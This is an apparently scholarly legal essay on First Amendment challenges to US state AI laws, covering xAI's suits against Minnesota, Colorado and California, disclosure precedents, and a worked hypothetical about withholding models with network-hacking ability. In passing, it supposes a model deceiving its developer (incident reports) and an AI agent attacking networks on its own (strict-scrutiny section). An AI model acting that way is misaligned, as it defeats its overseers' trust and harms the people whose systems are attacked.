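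The Minnesota Attorney General's Office, in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), argued that the challenged law regulates whether a tool may have a certain feature. It cited *Corley* and *Green v. Department of Justice* (2024), in which the D.C. Circuit compared selling tools that unlock copyrighted works to selling lock picks for breaking into bookstores. The law exempts tools that require substantial skill from a human creator. The state argued that people can therefore still make the same picture in a program such as Photoshop, so the law targets the technology rather than the picture. It asked for intermediate scrutiny under *Ward* but argued that the law would also survive strict scrutiny.

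xAI called the law a content-based ban. In a filing quoted in Techdirt's *Judge* (2026), it objected that the law has no exception for consent or for images of artistic, political or medical value. The law also applies to images that nobody shares, and to companies that didn't know what a user was doing. According to xAI, it would cover shirtless men and political parody. Minnesota replied that parody is exempt because the law covers only images realistic enough to fool a reasonable person.

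xAI has the better argument about classification. Under the law, Grok Imagine may add a hat to a photograph but not a bare chest, so whether the company breaks the law depends on what the picture shows. In *Corley*, by contrast, DeCSS unlocked a DVD no matter which film was on it. Minnesota also relied on its purpose, but after *Reed* a good purpose can't make such a law neutral.

The state has a stronger defense against a facial challenge, which seeks to strike down the whole law. Much of what the law covers, such as sexual images of real children, has no First Amendment protection.

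Minnesota also argued that xAI had no speech of its own at stake because users make the images. It said the company could not speak for those users either, since its rules forbid such images and it has sued people for making them. States could try the same argument against frontier developers, who commonly train their models to refuse requests for help with weapons. A developer could answer, as Barthold does, that designing guardrails is an editorial choice. A law that requires a particular guardrail takes that choice away, even from a company that would have chosen the same guardrail anyway.

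No court has decided which level of review applies to the Minnesota law. Judge Donovan Frank refused to block it on July 31 and again on September 4, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. He also thought the balance of harms and the public interest favored the state "steeply," but he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

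MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported that the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold on October 2 while xAI appeals. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Courts normally consider a challenger's chances before granting such an order, so the judges may have seen merit in xAI's claim, but the order is weak evidence of how they would classify the law. In early November, Kosseff wrote in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* (2026) that the appeal was likely to test whether a state can hold an AI company liable without proving what it knew or intended, which would matter for any rule about weapons instructions.

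### Colorado's AI Act

xAI's other lawsuit concerns a law with a very different goal. Colorado's 2024 AI Act covered systems that help decide matters such as hiring, lending and housing, and required reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. xAI argued that it would have to change its training data and its instructions to the model to fit the state's views on fairness and race. Relying partly on *Moody v. NetChoice*, the company asked for strict scrutiny.

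Colorado's AI Act exempted systems whose sole purpose was to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. The Justice Department, which joined xAI's lawsuit against the act in April 2026, argued that this exemption violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). A developer could also cite the exemption as evidence of viewpoint discrimination, because it favors one side's idea of fairness. The state could answer that hiring and lending are conduct, and that a ban on discriminating in those decisions burdens speech only incidentally. This argument is stronger for software that scores loan applications than for a chatbot that discusses race.

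The court has not chosen between these arguments. Both sides agreed to pause the case, and *Minute Order* (Chung, 2026) barred Colorado from enforcing the act, or any replacement passed in the same session, until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI has until 28 days after the state adopts final rules to make that request.

A narrower law has since replaced the act and takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). The rules were still in draft in late October, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent the state its objections (Crenshaw, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, 2026). The new law drops many of the provisions that xAI challenged, so some or all of the company's claims may be moot (EPIC, *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*). The case may therefore end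 without a ruling on the level of review.

### Drafting choices that affect the classification

Legislators can avoid some of these problems by choosing a neutral trigger. A threshold of 10^26 operations applies equally to a model trained on poetry and one trained on virology. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has revoked, set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. That difference has a good safety reason, but it lets a developer argue that the rule singles out a subject.

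Courts give more weight to a law's formal statements of purpose than to legislators' speeches. In *Sorrell*, the Supreme Court relied on Vermont's own legislative findings, which showed that the state wanted to make drug companies' marketing less effective. In *O'Brien*, the Court held that statements by a few members of Congress were not grounds for striking down the draft card law, since others who voted for it may not have shared their motives.

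Sponsors still have reason to be careful about what they say, because courts look at the record when a law has several purposes. Representative Jessica Hanson, the chief author of Minnesota's bill, told a committee that predators could weaponize the technology. That remark helps the state because it is about misuse of a tool. If the sponsor of a frontier AI law said it would make chatbots less biased or stop them from spreading misinformation, a developer would quote the remark as evidence that the law was about messages. A federal law meant to remove the "ideological bias" that Trump, in his December 2025 executive order, accused state laws of embedding in models would have the same problem.

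Exemptions can also affect whether a law is content-neutral. In its suit over California's training data law, xAI argued that exemptions for security and defense systems made the law content-based. LawAI, a research institute that studies AI law, thought this argument was weak because the exemptions depend on a system's purpose and not obviously on its content or viewpoint. An exemption for models that provide news or educational material would be riskier, since officials would have to judge the content of the models' output.

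An exemption can also make a law narrower while making it look more content-based. California's exclusion for information that is already public keeps a lot of harmless speech outside the law, but to apply it, officials would have to compare a model's answer with what others have published. That distinction resembles the one between specialized and general knowledge in *Holder*. Because California's law only requires companies to describe and report such risks, the exclusion does little to weaken the argument that the law is content-neutral. If a law banned certain answers, the same exclusion would help the state show that the law was narrowly tailored but make it harder to show that it was content-neutral.

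### Laws that reach only a dozen companies

The heavier duties in the three state laws apply to perhaps a dozen developers, which could look like discrimination against particular speakers. The best precedent for a developer is *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), which xAI cited in its suit against Minnesota. The state taxed the paper and ink that publications used but exempted the first $100,000 worth each year. In 1974 only 11 publishers owed anything, and the Star Tribune paid about two-thirds of the total. The Supreme Court struck down the tax, though it found no sign that legislators wanted to censor anyone. It objected that the tax singled out the press and, because of the exemption, fell on a few large newspapers.

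A revenue threshold of $500 million works somewhat like that exemption. A smaller company could train an equally dangerous model and avoid the heavier duties. A developer could argue that legislators singled out the largest companies for being prominent or unpopular.

But Minnesota had no good reason to tax ink more heavily than other goods, and the size of a newspaper had nothing to do with any harm from ink. More computing power generally makes a model more capable, so a computing threshold is plausibly connected to the danger. Revenue is less closely related to danger, but it strongly affects whether a company can afford audits and a security team. A state could also cite *TikTok* and *McCullen*, in which the Court accepted neutral reasons for singling out one company and one kind of clinic.

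The thresholds are therefore probably safe under intermediate scrutiny, and the computing threshold is safer than the revenue threshold. They would be much more suspect if legislators adjusted a number to target one company whose chatbot they disliked. A state could reduce that risk by recording why it chose each number and updating it as training methods change. An old computing threshold may miss dangerous models that developers have learned to train with less computing power, which would weaken the claim that the number tracks danger.

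### When a release needs approval

A content-neutral duty can still face constitutional problems if it requires a developer to get an official's permission before releasing a model. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints because officials can suppress speech by refusing or delaying a decision. How suspicious courts are depends on what the official is allowed to consider.

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a theater owner showed a film without first submitting it to the state's board of censors. Maryland conceded that the board would have approved the film, but convicted him anyway. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction and required three safeguards for such a system:

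- the censor has to go to court to stop a film, and has to prove that the film is unprotected;
- any restraint before the court rules has to be brief;
- the court has to decide promptly.

In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court unanimously held that these safeguards don't apply to a content-neutral permit system. Chicago required a permit for park events with more than 50 people. Officials normally had 14 days to decide, could extend this by another 14, and had to explain any refusal. They could refuse for 13 listed reasons, such as a conflict with another event, none of which concerned what a speaker might say. The Court required only that the standards be clear enough to guide officials and let judges review their decisions.

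If officials could block a release only because a developer had left the weights unprotected or couldn't shut the model down, the government would argue that the rule is like Chicago's permit. Even a standard such as "unreasonable risk" might be clear enough, since Chicago could deny a permit for an unreasonable danger to health or safety. If officials could also block a model for explaining how to make weapons, *Freedman* would be the closer precedent. The government might then have to go to court quickly and prove its case, which would be difficult if testing took months.

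Even a content-neutral permit requirement might not survive a legal challenge. A city has to schedule rallies because two can't use the same field at once, but one company's model release doesn't prevent another's. The Court also stressed that Chicago's rule covered picnickers and soccer players as well as speakers. A developer could argue that a permit to publish a model mainly restricts a means of communication, so the Chicago case doesn't apply. The government would reply that its rule also covers models that run machinery or manage computer networks.

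New York's filing requirement raises a smaller problem, even though officials have no express power to reject a filing on safety grounds. In *Thomas v. Collins* (1945), which Barthold cites as a case about the right to hear speakers, the Supreme Court struck down a Texas rule that union organizers needed a license before soliciting members. The license was little more than a registration, so a rule can fail even when officials have almost no discretion. But New York's rule looks more like ordinary business registration, because it requires companies to file ownership and contact details before they operate a commercial service, while Texas applied its rule to a speech at a union rally.

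SB 1047 largely avoided the problem by letting the developer decide whether to release a model. No official had to approve a model in advance, and the state could have sued a company that released one despite an unreasonable risk. The threat of a large penalty could still have discouraged a company from releasing a safe model, but a court would have heard the evidence before imposing the penalty.

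## Duties to publish safety information

The three state AI safety laws mostly require developers to publish and report information, so *Ward* is an awkward precedent for them. The New York City sound rule in *Ward* was content-neutral because it applied to all music alike. California's SB 53 requires large developers to write about particular subjects, including their danger thresholds and how they protect their model weights, so compliance depends on what a developer says.

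The Supreme Court treated a similar duty as content-based in *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988). North Carolina made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of the money they had raised over the past year had reached charities. The figure was factual, but the Court reasoned that making people say what they would otherwise leave out changes the content of their speech. It struck the rule down, partly because the state could have published the fundraisers' financial filings itself.

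If courts applied strict scrutiny to every required disclosure, laws requiring ingredient lists and securities filings would be at risk. A state defending a duty to publish safety information usually argues that the law regulates commercial speech, such as advertising that proposes or closely concerns a transaction. Courts generally apply a form of intermediate scrutiny to laws regulating commercial speech, even content-based ones, so a state that wins this argument can avoid the least-restrictive-means requirement.

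### From Central Hudson to Fox

The main test for commercial speech comes from *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corp. v. Public Service Commission* (1980). During the fuel shortage of 1973, New York barred electric utilities from advertising that encouraged people to use electricity, and it kept the ban after the shortage ended. The Supreme Court struck it down and set four conditions for restricting commercial speech:

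- the First Amendment protects the speech at all, which means that it concerns lawful activity and is not misleading;
- the government has a substantial interest;
- the restriction directly advances that interest;
- the restriction is "not more extensive than is necessary."

New York's advertising ban failed only the last condition. Saving energy was a substantial interest, and advertising affects demand. But the ban also covered advertisements for efficient devices such as heat pumps, and the state had not shown that a milder rule would fail. As a less restrictive alternative, the Court suggested that New York could have required the advertisements to disclose facts about efficiency and cost.

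The Court held in *Board of Trustees v. Fox* that "not more extensive than is necessary" does not require the least restrictive means, though the phrase sounds as if it does. It decided the case on June 29, 1989, a week after *Ward*. The State University of New York barred most private businesses from operating on its campuses. Students sued after campus police arrested a saleswoman who was showing china and crystal to students in a dormitory room and refused to leave.

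Justice Scalia admitted that some of the Court's earlier statements supported a least-restrictive-means test. But *Ward* and *O'Brien* had not imposed one on rules that burden political speech, and he thought it would be strange to give commercial speech more protection. He required only a "reasonable" fit between the restriction and its purpose, which the government had to prove.

Courts still consider less restrictive alternatives, as they do in the cases after *Ward*. In *City of Cincinnati v. Discovery Network* (1993), the Court said that numerous and obvious milder measures are relevant to whether a fit is reasonable. In *Thompson v. Western States Medical Center* (2002), it struck down a ban on advertising custom-mixed drugs and wrote that the government must choose a less restrictive measure if one would achieve its interests. That is hard to reconcile with *Fox*, which the Court has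 never overruled. A state relying on *Central Hudson* should therefore be ready to explain why it did not choose the obvious alternatives.

### The easier test for plain facts

Courts apply an even more lenient test to some disclosure requirements. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised to women injured by a contraceptive device. He promised that they would owe no legal fees if they lost, but didn't mention that they might owe court costs. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission. It held that a state may require an advertiser to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of a service, as long as the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome.

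The Court also refused to consider whether Ohio had a less restrictive alternative, noting that its commercial speech decisions had recommended disclosure as a milder option than a ban. A ban keeps a fact from everyone, while a disclosure rule overrides only an advertiser's small interest in keeping it from customers.

*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) made *Zauderer* harder to use. California required licensed pregnancy centers, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. Justice Thomas, writing for five justices, held that *Zauderer* did not apply because the notice was about the state's services rather than the centers' own, and because abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic." He added that the state could have told women about its programs with a public information campaign.

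A separate rule required unlicensed centers to disclose that they had no medical license. Although this was a fact about the centers themselves, the rule failed even under *Zauderer* because California had shown only a hypothetical harm and the notice, required in as many as 13 languages, could drown out a center's own message. Thomas added that the Court was not questioning the legality of long-accepted safety warnings or factual, uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

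Lower courts have disagreed about how controversial a required warning can be. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe how the Ninth Circuit upheld a warning about cell phone radiation in 2019 because it didn't make shops take sides in a heated political dispute. But courts later struck down warnings about cancer risks from acrylamide and the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger. Experts also disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, so a developer could cite those rulings to challenge a required risk statement even if AI safety were not a partisan issue.

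Courts also disagree about whether *Zauderer* applies when a state isn't trying to prevent deception. A minority of judges would limit it to that purpose. xAI has argued for the same limit in the first major free speech case about an AI transparency law.

### xAI's challenge to the training data law

California's AB 2013 requires developers who offer generative AI systems to the public to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, when the developer collected them, and whether they contain copyrighted works or personal information. Unlike SB 53, the law has no size threshold. xAI, which has since renamed itself SpaceXAI, sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the first disclosures were due.

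xAI argued in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that its choice of data is a trade secret that gives it an edge over rivals. It said consumers care about how a model performs, not about its datasets, so disclosure would mainly benefit competitors. It also argued that AB 2013 compels speech based on content and viewpoint and fails strict scrutiny, and that the law would also fail any other test because it was "not at all tailored" to informing consumers. The company said the law was too vague and took its property without compensation.

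On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training disclosure law. He reasoned, in a passage quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, that the training data summaries it requires are probably commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models. For example, someone who wants medical answers might check whether a model was trained on medical data.

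xAI had argued that California really wanted to root out bias and so influence what Grok, its chatbot, says. Bernal found that the remark about biased data came from a labor federation that supported the bill, not from a legislator or the text. Some customers might use the summaries to avoid models they thought politically slanted, but he thought they were entitled to.

Bernal then had to choose between *Zauderer* and *Central Hudson*. He was inclined to see the summaries as factual and uncontroversial, but he noted that the Supreme Court had rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising, so he applied *Central Hudson*. In his view, it "strains credulity" to say that no consumer could learn anything useful from a summary of training data.

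Bernal left open whether the law is properly tailored. Evidence might still show that the summaries are of little use for important decisions, or that the law requires more than consumers need. California may also have to prove that the information does more than satisfy curiosity, which alone usually isn't a substantial interest. Bernal wrote that xAI had a "distinct possibility of prevailing" but had not shown that it would probably win. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), he criticized the company for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals."

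The amount of detail California requires affects the two open questions in opposite ways. Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that OpenAI and Anthropic have posted fairly general summaries. If the state accepts summaries like these, the burden is light and xAI will struggle to show that it must reveal any secrets. But vague summaries also give consumers less information, which makes it harder for the state to show that the law directly advances its interest. If the state demands more detail, the summaries become more useful but also more intrusive. Under *Fox*, California has to choose a reasonable amount of detail, not the ideal amount.

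### What the appeal could change

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard arguments on November 18. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported that the court had not ruled by November 28 and that AB 2013 remained in effect. Bernal has paused the rest of the case.

xAI still wants strict scrutiny. In its reply brief it said that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals which data to collect. California called the summaries factual product information that helps people compare systems and judge where their limitations might come from. It added that the company had not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end. The answer matters because a state could describe almost any fact about a company as useful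 to some customer.

Several groups filed briefs supporting California. A group of 29 organizations and scholars, led by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), compared the summaries to nutrition labels and asked for *Zauderer* review, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026). They noted that xAI had already posted a disclosure without apparent harm and could add any context it wanted. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) also called for relaxed review of laws that give people accurate information about commercial products.

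Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at LASST, expects California to defeat xAI's lawsuit, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. But a broad free speech ruling for xAI could also threaten SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. A ruling on trade secrets or vagueness would probably damage them less, partly because SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish.

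Even if the Ninth Circuit rules that training data summaries are commercial speech, that ruling may not protect SB 53. A list of data sources describes something that already exists, while a risk assessment may also require a company to predict harm. The Ninth Circuit has repeatedly been stricter about laws that require companies to state opinions than about laws that require them to state facts.

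### Reports that call for opinions

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the social media company challenged a California law that required large platforms to file reports with the state twice a year, which the state would publish. Platforms had to say whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation, and how they dealt with posts in each one. A trial judge applied *Zauderer* and refused to block the law, but the Ninth Circuit reversed.

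California argued that the reports only described policies the companies already had. The appeals court suggested that a state might be able to require companies to disclose their existing policies, but this law made them restate those policies in categories the state had chosen. Deciding what counts as hate speech or misinformation means taking a position on a disputed political question. The court therefore held that the reports were not commercial speech and that the law probably failed strict scrutiny. A less restrictive law, it said, could require platforms to disclose whether they moderated certain categories without making them define those categories publicly.

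*NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) is more relevant to AI safety because it concerned risk reports. California required online businesses to assess whether new features could expose children to harmful content, and to plan how to reduce the risk. The attorney general could demand the reports, which were otherwise confidential, but the Ninth Circuit held that the First Amendment still applied. It used strict scrutiny because businesses had to give an opinion about which speech was harmful to children and then act on it, which the court likened to making them censors for the state. The court said California could instead have encouraged parents to use filters or enforced its existing criminal laws.

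The panel also wrote that a duty to measure and report other kinds of risk might not be a problem. It objected to required reports on the danger of children seeing disfavored speech. An AI developer that reports that someone could steal its model weights isn't judging anyone's speech. A developer that reports that its model could explain how to make a virus comes closer to doing so, but the danger of a biological attack is very different from the danger of a child reading something upsetting.

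### Emissions data and predictions about the climate

The Ninth Circuit distinguished more sharply between facts and predictions in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, decided on November 9, 2026. Business groups had challenged two California climate laws. SB 253 requires companies with over $1 billion in revenue to publish their greenhouse gas emissions. They must report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy (Scopes 1 and 2) and, starting in 2027, emissions from suppliers, customers and others in their supply chains (Scope 3). SB 261 requires companies with over $500 million in revenue to publish reports on the financial risks they face from climate change.

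A divided Ninth Circuit panel allowed only SB 253's Scope 1 and 2 emissions reporting to continue. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the majority compared a company's data on its own emissions to a product warning for investors. Companies did not have to accept blame or endorse the state's climate policy. The court treated the data as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, without deciding whether *Zauderer* would have been enough. California had studies showing that such reporting reduced emissions by about 7% to 8%.

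The court applied strict scrutiny to Scope 3 because data on other companies' emissions was too loosely connected to the reporting company's own business to count as commercial speech. The level of review affected how the judges treated alternatives. The business groups had suggested that California estimate emissions itself. The court rejected this as a reason to block the law for Scopes 1 and 2, but it counted state estimates among the less burdensome alternatives that helped defeat the Scope 3 requirement. Scope 3 reports were also less accurate because companies would often have had to guess at their suppliers' emissions, so the comparison isn't perfect.

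SB 261 also failed strict scrutiny. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court distinguished a record of past emissions from predictions about future legislation, lawsuits and reputational harm. The law also required companies to judge how climate change should influence their strategy, which the court considered a value judgment on a politically contested subject.

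The ruling is preliminary, and more appeals are possible. If it stands, it should help California defend AB 2013, because a Ninth Circuit panel normally has to follow an earlier panel's ruling and training data is a fact about the developer's own product. But it makes parts of SB 53 harder to defend because SB 53, like SB 261, requires large companies to publish assessments of uncertain future risks.

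### Reports that only the state sees

SB 53 also requires confidential reports, including summaries of the risks from a developer's internal use of its models. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court reviewed California's requirement that charities confidentially give its attorney general the names and addresses of their largest donors. The state wanted this information mainly to investigate fraud. Two conservative charities argued that the requirement would deter donors who feared harassment.

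The Court ruled 6–3 for the charities. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the requirement had to be narrowly tailored to an important interest but didn't have to be the least restrictive means. The majority did not agree on the level of review. Roberts and two others chose exacting scrutiny, Justice Thomas preferred strict scrutiny, and Justices Alito and Gorsuch thought the law failed under either test.

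California lost because it collected far more donor lists than it used. About 60,000 charities renewed their registration each year, but the trial judge had found no investigation that collecting the lists in advance had helped. The state had not seriously considered asking for a list only when it suspected a particular charity. Its promise to keep the lists confidential also carried less weight because it had accidentally put nearly 2,000 of these filings on its website. Roberts cited *McCullen* and wrote that the state could not justify the burden by its own convenience.

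SB 53 looks better on each of these points, except that nobody yet knows how well the state will keep the companies' risk summaries confidential. Only a few companies have to file them, and all of those companies build the technology the law covers. The state also couldn't easily wait until it suspected a problem before asking for the summaries, because outsiders can't see how a company uses an unreleased model. California should still record how its Office of Emergency Services uses the summaries. If the office doesn't use them, a developer could compare them to the donor lists that the attorney general collected but didn't use.

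However, the donor case may not supply the right test. The Court was protecting people's freedom to join and support groups without the government knowing, and a report about an AI model doesn't reveal anyone's political associations. *NetChoice* would help a developer more, because the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to confidential reports on the ground that companies had to write opinions in them.

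### Sorting the statements

SB 53 and the other two laws require disclosures that range from simple facts to predictions about disasters. The table shows how a court that followed the Ninth Circuit's recent decisions might treat each duty. New York and Illinois are in other federal circuits, whose judges don't have to follow those decisions. No court has yet ruled on these duties.

| Required statement | What the company has to say | Likely review |
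|---|---|---|
| A new model's release date, intended uses and restrictions | Facts about a product | *Zauderer* or *Central Hudson* |
| How the company secures unreleased weights | Facts about its own practices | Probably *Central Hudson* |
| Its danger thresholds and safeguards | A policy that reflects its own judgment | Uncertain, perhaps *Central Hudson* |
| Published summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | Test results and predictions | Uncertain, with a real chance of strict scrutiny |
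| Confidential summaries of risks from internal use | Predictions about models that may not be for sale | Uncertain |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Mostly facts about what happened | Probably intermediate scrutiny or less |
| Ownership and contact details in New York | Facts about the company | Probably rational-basis review or *Zauderer* |

The safety framework is difficult to classify because it describes a company's opinions. A company that writes "we treat a model as dangerous if it can help a novice make a nerve agent" is reporting its policy, but it also has to form a view about what is dangerous. The state can say that it leaves this view to the company, and that the judges in *X Corp.* suggested a state might require a company to publish its existing policies. A developer would answer that SB 53 requires it to create a policy on topics the state has chosen, and that the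 state's definition of catastrophic risk shapes what the policy says.

California probably has the better argument about the framework. The topics concern the developer's own products and security, not other people's speech, and the law doesn't require the developer to agree that the dangers are serious. A company could set a high threshold, explain that it thinks the risks are exaggerated, and still comply. Under the social media law, by contrast, merely defining "misinformation" in a public report would have drawn a platform into a political dispute.

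The published risk summaries are more vulnerable. Suppose a developer reports that volunteers with access to its model completed 60% of a harmless laboratory task, compared with 40% for those without it. Those results are historical facts about a product, much like last year's emissions. If the developer must also say whether the model creates a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths, it has to predict who will misuse the model and whether anyone will stop them. After *Sanchez*, a court could easily treat that as a predictive judgment on a contested subject.

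The state could reply that engineers routinely make this kind of prediction about bridges and aircraft, and that it is much less political than deciding how climate change should affect a business strategy. That is a good distinction, and *NetChoice* did not rule it out. But the *Sanchez* majority objected to predictions as well as value judgments, so California can't rely on the distinction.

Another problem with calling these summaries commercial speech is that information that protects the public may have little to do with a purchase. Buyers may want to know whether a model could leak their data or make mistakes, but the main victims of a biological attack would be people who had never used the model. The problem is greatest for models that a company uses internally and may never intend to sell. California could argue that business customers and investors care whether a developer might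 cause a disaster and face enormous liability. The court accepted a similar argument about a company's own emissions but rejected it for its suppliers' emissions.

Incident reports are easier to defend because they mostly describe events. A developer may need some judgment to decide whether a model deceived it in a way that materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, but the report is still based on something the model did. The audit reports Illinois requires raise a different issue, because a developer must publish an outsider's criticism of its work. But the auditor checks the developer against the developer's own framework, so the report is more like the auditor's opinion in a public company's accounts than a political statement.

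### What strict scrutiny would demand

If a court applied strict scrutiny to the risk summaries, a developer could argue that California could encourage voluntary reports instead, which the Ninth Circuit named as a less restrictive alternative in the climate case. California could cite its legislature's findings that voluntary reporting had left gaps, but it would need evidence that incentives couldn't close them.

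A developer could also suggest that the state test models itself and publish the results, much as North Carolina could have published the filings it received from fundraisers. But officials can test an unreleased model only if its developer gives them access, and a law requiring access might be more intrusive than one requiring a summary.

Direct regulation is another alternative to requiring publication. In *Sanchez*, the Ninth Circuit said that California could reduce emissions by regulating them directly, which would restrict less speech than making companies write about them. By the same reasoning, a state could require developers to guard their weights and test their models instead of publishing reports about these measures. The vetoed SB 1047 would have done roughly that. A developer could therefore win a case against a transparency law by arguing that the state should have passed a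 stricter safety law, which would be an awkward argument for the industry to make.

Legislators can lower the risk by requiring test results and descriptions of safeguards in one section and predictions in another. They can also let companies state their own view of the danger. Separate sections matter because a court may strike down a valid requirement along with an invalid one if it can't separate the two. The trial court in *Sanchez* now has to decide whether the Scope 3 requirement can be removed from SB 253. If it can't, companies might not have to report even their own emissions.

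## One safety rule taken through each test

A law that requires developers to withhold dangerous models avoids most disputes over compelled speech, but it can burden speech more heavily than a duty to publish. Whether it survives in court depends on the level of scrutiny and, under intermediate scrutiny, on how much *McCullen* added to *Ward*.

### An invented statute

Suppose a state passes a law for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The law is invented, but its parts resemble real proposals. Each developer must:

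- guard the model's weights against theft;
- test, before release, whether the model can break into a well-defended computer network without human help;
- hold back a model that can do this until its safeguards pass a retest, which the state schedules 90 days later.

The numbers are invented too. Developers finish 20 covered models in a year, and five of them have the dangerous ability. The test flags those five and, by mistake, three harmless models. It clears the other 12. The eight flagged models wait 90 days each, a total of 720 days of delay, including 270 for the harmless models. Without the law, the dangerous models would cause ten serious break-ins a year. The law prevents eight.

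A developer sues and proposes four familiar alternatives: making companies pay for harm afterward, prosecuting people who misuse models, requiring companies to disclose test results, and relying on voluntary commitments. It also proposes a small change to the law, which would add a more careful second test within 10 days of the first. The second test would clear the three harmless models, so they would wait 10 days instead of 90.

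| Measure | Break-ins prevented, out of ten | Total delay |
|---|---|---|
| The statute | 8 | 720 days |
| The four alternatives together | 6 | None |
| The statute with a second test | 8 | 480 days |

If releasing a model counts as speech, a court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, because the safety test measures what a model does to other machines. Some lawyers disagree. *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) argues that a language model is a form of speech because engineers choose and weigh the writing it learns from, much as an editor compiles an anthology. Paradis didn't think it mattered that people can't read the raw weights, since they can't read the etchings on a CD either.

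Paradis was answering Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein, who argued in *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (2024) that a law like California's vetoed SB 1047 restricts weights because of what the weights do, so it should get intermediate scrutiny at most. The CD comparison is weak because a CD plays back a recording someone made, while a model produces sentences nobody has written. But the argument about editing has some support in *Moody v. NetChoice*, so a state should also know how its law would do under strict scrutiny.

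### Under strict scrutiny

The state would have little trouble showing a compelling interest in preventing serious attacks on computer networks. It would then have to prove that no measure that burdens speech less would work as well, while the developer would only have to suggest a plausible alternative.

If the state can prove the figures, it can defeat the four familiar alternatives, because together they prevent six break-ins and the law prevents eight. It can also explain the gap well. In his article on AI outputs, Salib points out that a company can't pay for the largest disasters, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it too little. Prosecutors can charge a criminal who misuses a model, but if an agent attacks a network on its own, there may be no criminal to charge. Disclosure warns people about a dangerous model without making it safer, and a company can abandon a voluntary commitment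 when a competitor gets ahead.

The second test, however, defeats the law under strict scrutiny because it would prevent the same eight break-ins with 240 fewer days of delay. Even 24 fewer days would have been enough. If the legislature added the second test to the law, the developer could then propose a retest after 80 days. Strict scrutiny is hard to satisfy partly because a challenger needs only one less restrictive alternative that is just as safe.

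### Under *Ward* alone

The state easily meets *Ward*'s first condition, because there would be ten break-ins without the law and two with it. To win, the developer has to show that a substantial part of the burden does nothing for the state's goal, and pointing to the second test isn't enough to show that.

The three harmless models account for more than a third of the delay, which looks substantial. The state would answer that when the test flags a model, nobody knows whether that model is harmless, so it makes sense to hold all eight. A court that followed *Ward* closely would probably leave the choice of testing method to the state and uphold the law.

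If the legislature instead held all 20 models for 90 days whatever their results, the total delay would rise to 1,800 days, and 1,080 of those would fall on the 12 models that had already passed. The state would still prevent only eight break-ins, so most of this burden would be useless, though the state could try to show that its test often misses dangerous models.

Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein wrote that a rule might also fail if officials rejected every developer's safety certification without reading it, or deliberately set a standard that no model could meet. But they didn't think a rule was invalid just because developers don't yet know how to build good enough safeguards. They compared such a rule to a ban on fires in a dry year, which temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies.

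That comparison works less well for developers who publish their weights. As Salib and colleagues acknowledged, a developer probably can't meet such safety requirements once anyone can download the model. For these developers, a 90-day hold could become permanent. The Supreme Court stressed in *TikTok* that the law before it was a conditional ban, so a developer with no realistic way to meet the condition would have a better case. It could challenge the law only as applied to itself.

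Developers might also object that the law ignores smaller models with the same ability. TikTok made a similar argument about other apps that collect data, and the Supreme Court replied that the government doesn't have to address every part of a problem at once. The state would still need a good reason for its threshold, because judges may doubt a law's stated purpose if its gaps seem arbitrary.

### Under *Ward* as read in *McCullen*

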